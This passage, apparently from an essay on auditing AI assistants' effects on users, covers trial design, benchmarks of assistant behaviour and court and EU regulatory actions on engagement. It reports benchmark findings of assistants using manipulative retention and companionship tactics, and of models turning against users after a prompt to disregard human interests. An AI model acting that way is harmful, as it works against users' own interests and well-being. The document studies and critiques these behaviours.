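A student whose assistant writes their essays could pass all seven tests. They use it about as much as they planned, want no limit, would want a lot of money to give it up during term, and feel no pressure to keep using it. Only an exam taken without the assistant would show how little they had learned. An audit therefore needs at least one measure of what the user is supposed to get out of the activity, which for a course is learning.

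### An average that hides a fifth of users

Suppose that people use an assistant for 60 minutes a day on average, and that this falls to 51 when the auditor offers limits. The company could report that 85% of use is wanted, and that the average user would like to cut back by only nine minutes. But in this invented case nobody cut nine minutes. Four fifths of users cut 2 minutes and one fifth cut 37:

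0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 37 = 1.6 + 7.4 = 9.

The smaller group accounts for 82% of the reduction. If its members started at 100 minutes and everyone else at 50, which also gives an average of 60, the smaller group cut its use by 37% and everyone else by 4%. So the result supports the argument from heavy use for most people but counts against it for the smaller group. In a product with 10 million users, that group would be 2 million people, each spending about 225 hours a year more than they would with a limit.

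Unwanted social media use is also unevenly distributed. Allcott and colleagues found that self-control problems add more than an hour a day for 32% of participants, but very little for many others.

Finding the fifth is hard because the auditor can't see how much a given person would have used the assistant without a limit, and people's use varies anyway. If 25% of the people with limits cut their use by at least half an hour, but so did 5% of the people without them, the limits explain the cuts made by roughly 20% of the people who had them.

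An auditor does better to decide before the trial who is likely to respond, such as people who say they use the assistant more than they would like, and then compare those people across the groups. An auditor who picks the subgroup afterwards can find a fifth of users who seem troubled in almost any data. Picking the heaviest users isn't reliable either, because if the people who cut 37 minutes had started at 60 like everyone else, selecting by hours of use would have missed them.

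### How many people a pause needs

The auditor also needs enough participants. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With two groups of equal size and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

Here d is the effect size in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the statistical power. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week break from AI, and for an effect of that size n is about 1,570.

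Measuring loneliness before the trial as well reduces this number, because the auditor can adjust for each person's starting loneliness. If the earlier and later answers correlate at r, the auditor can multiply n by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 reduces it to about 565 per group, or a little over 700 recruits per group if a fifth drop out. But 0.8 is optimistic for anything as changeable as mood, and at 0.5 the trial would still need nearly 1,180 people to finish in each group.

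Trial size matters because a small trial can easily miss real harm. With 100 people per group and no earlier measurement, a company would miss a real effect of 0.10 about nine times in ten, and could then truthfully report that it had found no significant harm. The auditor should fix the size of the trial in advance and report the whole range of effects that the results allow. Critics' studies should meet the same standard, because significant results from trials that are small for the effect they study tend to exaggerate it. With about 310 people per group, roughly the size of the two-week experiment, a single comparison has 80% power only for effects of about 0.22 or larger, or 0.13 if an earlier measurement has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome.

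An average effect of 0.10 could also come from an effect of 0.50 on one fifth of users and none on the rest. If the auditor could identify that fifth beforehand, a trial with only those users would need about 63 people per group. A few good questions at recruitment could therefore save more money than any other part of the design.

### What tests of replies measure

Trials take months, and a company may release several models in that time. Benchmarks, which give a model a fixed set of prompts and score its replies, can take only hours. Several now score how assistants treat their users.

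*HumaneBench*, from the company Building Humane Technology, is the benchmark most directly about users' interests. Rumage (2025) describes it as a test of whether models protect human well-being. It gives each model 800 scenarios and scores the replies on eight principles. ForkLog reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but that 67% began to act harmfully after a simple prompt to disregard human interests. This result is useful evidence of how easily an app built on a model could turn it against users, but weaker evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour.

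Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 models for six "dark patterns", design tricks that work against a user's intentions. They used 660 prompts meant to provoke these patterns, some written by the researchers and others generated by language models. Three of the 14 models also judged the replies. "User retention" appeared in 77% of the relevant conversations on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The label is misleading because the category covers attempts to create a sense of friendship and doesn't measure whether anyone stays. The prompts were adversarial and the models are now old, so the figures don't show how often people meet this behaviour today.

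*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) derived 368 prompts from 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with AI. A model rated four assistants' replies for traits that reinforce companionship, such as flattery, and traits that maintain boundaries, such as pointing the user towards other people. All four assistants reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the same measures with three judges instead of one, and all three disagreed with one another in only about 1.6% of cases.

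Agreement between judges doesn't show that the label is right. Kaffee and colleagues count follow-up questions as a retention strategy when they prolong a conversation beyond what the user needs to know. But someone who says they had a terrible day might find the assistant cold if it asked nothing. Benchmarks like this rest on a view of what is good for users, so premise 4 applies to them as much as to any welfare-based target. Publishing the criteria at least lets people object to them.

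*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the largest effort and combines 809 measures from 26 benchmarks, including *HumaneBench*. A model plays a teenage or adult user in six-turn conversations, which can reveal behaviour that appears only when a user presses. Ten models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The models differed more in avoiding harm, where scores ranged from 29.8% to 68.4%, than in helpfulness.

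The pass rate was 1.7% on one measure, which required assistants to avoid messages that invite the user to continue or come back. Nearly every assistant may be pushing users to return, or the criterion may also count ordinary offers of more help. An auditor would need to read the transcripts to tell which, and then test whether removing the offers changes how long people stay and whether they mind the change.

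The same benchmark detects cases like the student's, which the seven tests can miss. In one conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but when the student insisted, it wrote the whole essay, "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations.

Outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and their majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of cases. But on four measures taken from *HumaneBench*, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time. They agreed least about whether a model was helping someone learn, which is what an auditor would want to know about the student.

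Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that their scores are proxies, and that passing a test of support for users' agency doesn't show that anyone becomes more autonomous. Tests with simulated users can't show whether real people lose touch with friends or neglect studying for an exam. The same reply can also affect two people differently. "I'm here anytime" may help one person through a bad night and give another a reason not to call a friend.

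Trials suggest that an assistant's replies are a poor guide to its effects on users. The warmest models in the four-week British trial would probably do badly on *INTIMA*, yet they had no detectable effect on emotional health. In the French experiment, people became lonelier through conversations they enjoyed with ordinary AI tools. A benchmark can show that an assistant presses people to stay, which is evidence about premise 3, but it can't show that an assistant with a good score is good for anyone. An auditor could test whether a score predicts effects on users by randomly giving them one of two versions with different scores and comparing how their lives go afterward.

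### What courts and regulators ask

*K.G.M. v. Meta*, the Los Angeles trial at which Zuckerberg defended time spent as a proxy for value, ended in March 2026. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that the jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. US law shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

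The case followed the rule in premise 3, because the plaintiff had to prove the specific harm she alleged, and the jury found that she had. One verdict can't show how many other users the same features harmed. Negligence law also requires only that a company take reasonable care to avoid harm, so a product can meet that standard without benefiting its users.

In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million because it had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. A judge later added $567 million and ruled that the company must take measures to protect its youngest users. Concealment matters to the argument from heavy use because people who don't know about a harm can't have taken it into account when they chose.

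European regulators have challenged engagement as a target. In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations under the Digital Services Act, the EU's rulebook for online platforms (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In November, it added preliminary findings about "rabbit holes", where the feed keeps showing similar videos on subjects such as sadness or body image. An official told reporters that the case was "addressing a business model" built on engagement (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

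*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to users' "explicit preferences". This remedy is relevant to AI assistants because it would replace one kind of evidence about what users want with another, which is a milder demand than replacing users' tastes with a regulator's. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it already gives people direct control over what they see.

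The Act also requires safeguards to be effective, which comes close to requiring an audit like the one above. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) criticises TikTok for measuring its user tools by how many people adopt them instead of by what they change. The company also supports its risk rating with counts of videos removed for breaking its rules, although the problem is repeated videos that break none. A company that reported how many users had set a limit on its assistant, but not whether their use fell, would make the same mistake.

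On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would require companies to let people switch off features that can encourage compulsive use. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, described the aim as "more choice and control for consumers" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). That aim is close to Sugden's standard that a company serves people by widening their options.

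Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act leaves too much of the work to users. An audit could test this objection by checking how many people change the autoplay setting when it is on by default and when it is off by default. If hardly anyone changes it in either case, the default determines whether most people have autoplay on. The proposal also covers AI agents that act on people's behalf, but Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it would protect consumers well in those cases.

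Rules specific to companion chatbots require less. New York's law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind people during long conversations that they aren't talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243 has similar requirements, and also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

| Measure | Status | Standard of user interest |
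|---|---|---|
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | Judge refused a new trial in June 2026; Meta and YouTube appealed in July | Freedom from harm that reasonable care would prevent |
| New Mexico's case against Meta | Jury verdict in March 2026; further order in August; Meta said it would appeal the verdict | Honest information, and protection of minors |
| Digital Services Act findings on TikTok | Preliminary; a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue | Well-being, and what users say they want |
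| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal; Parliament and Council had yet to take positions in November 2026 | The user's own choice, with workable controls |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Safety in a crisis, and knowing that the chatbot isn't human |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | In force since January 2026; annual reports start in July 2027 | The same, with extra protection for minors |

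California's reports will go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and must include how often an operator referred users to crisis services. That number is useful but hard to interpret alone, since it could fall because fewer users are in crisis or because the chatbot detects them less reliably. It also doesn't cover lonely users who are never in crisis but see a little less of other people each month.
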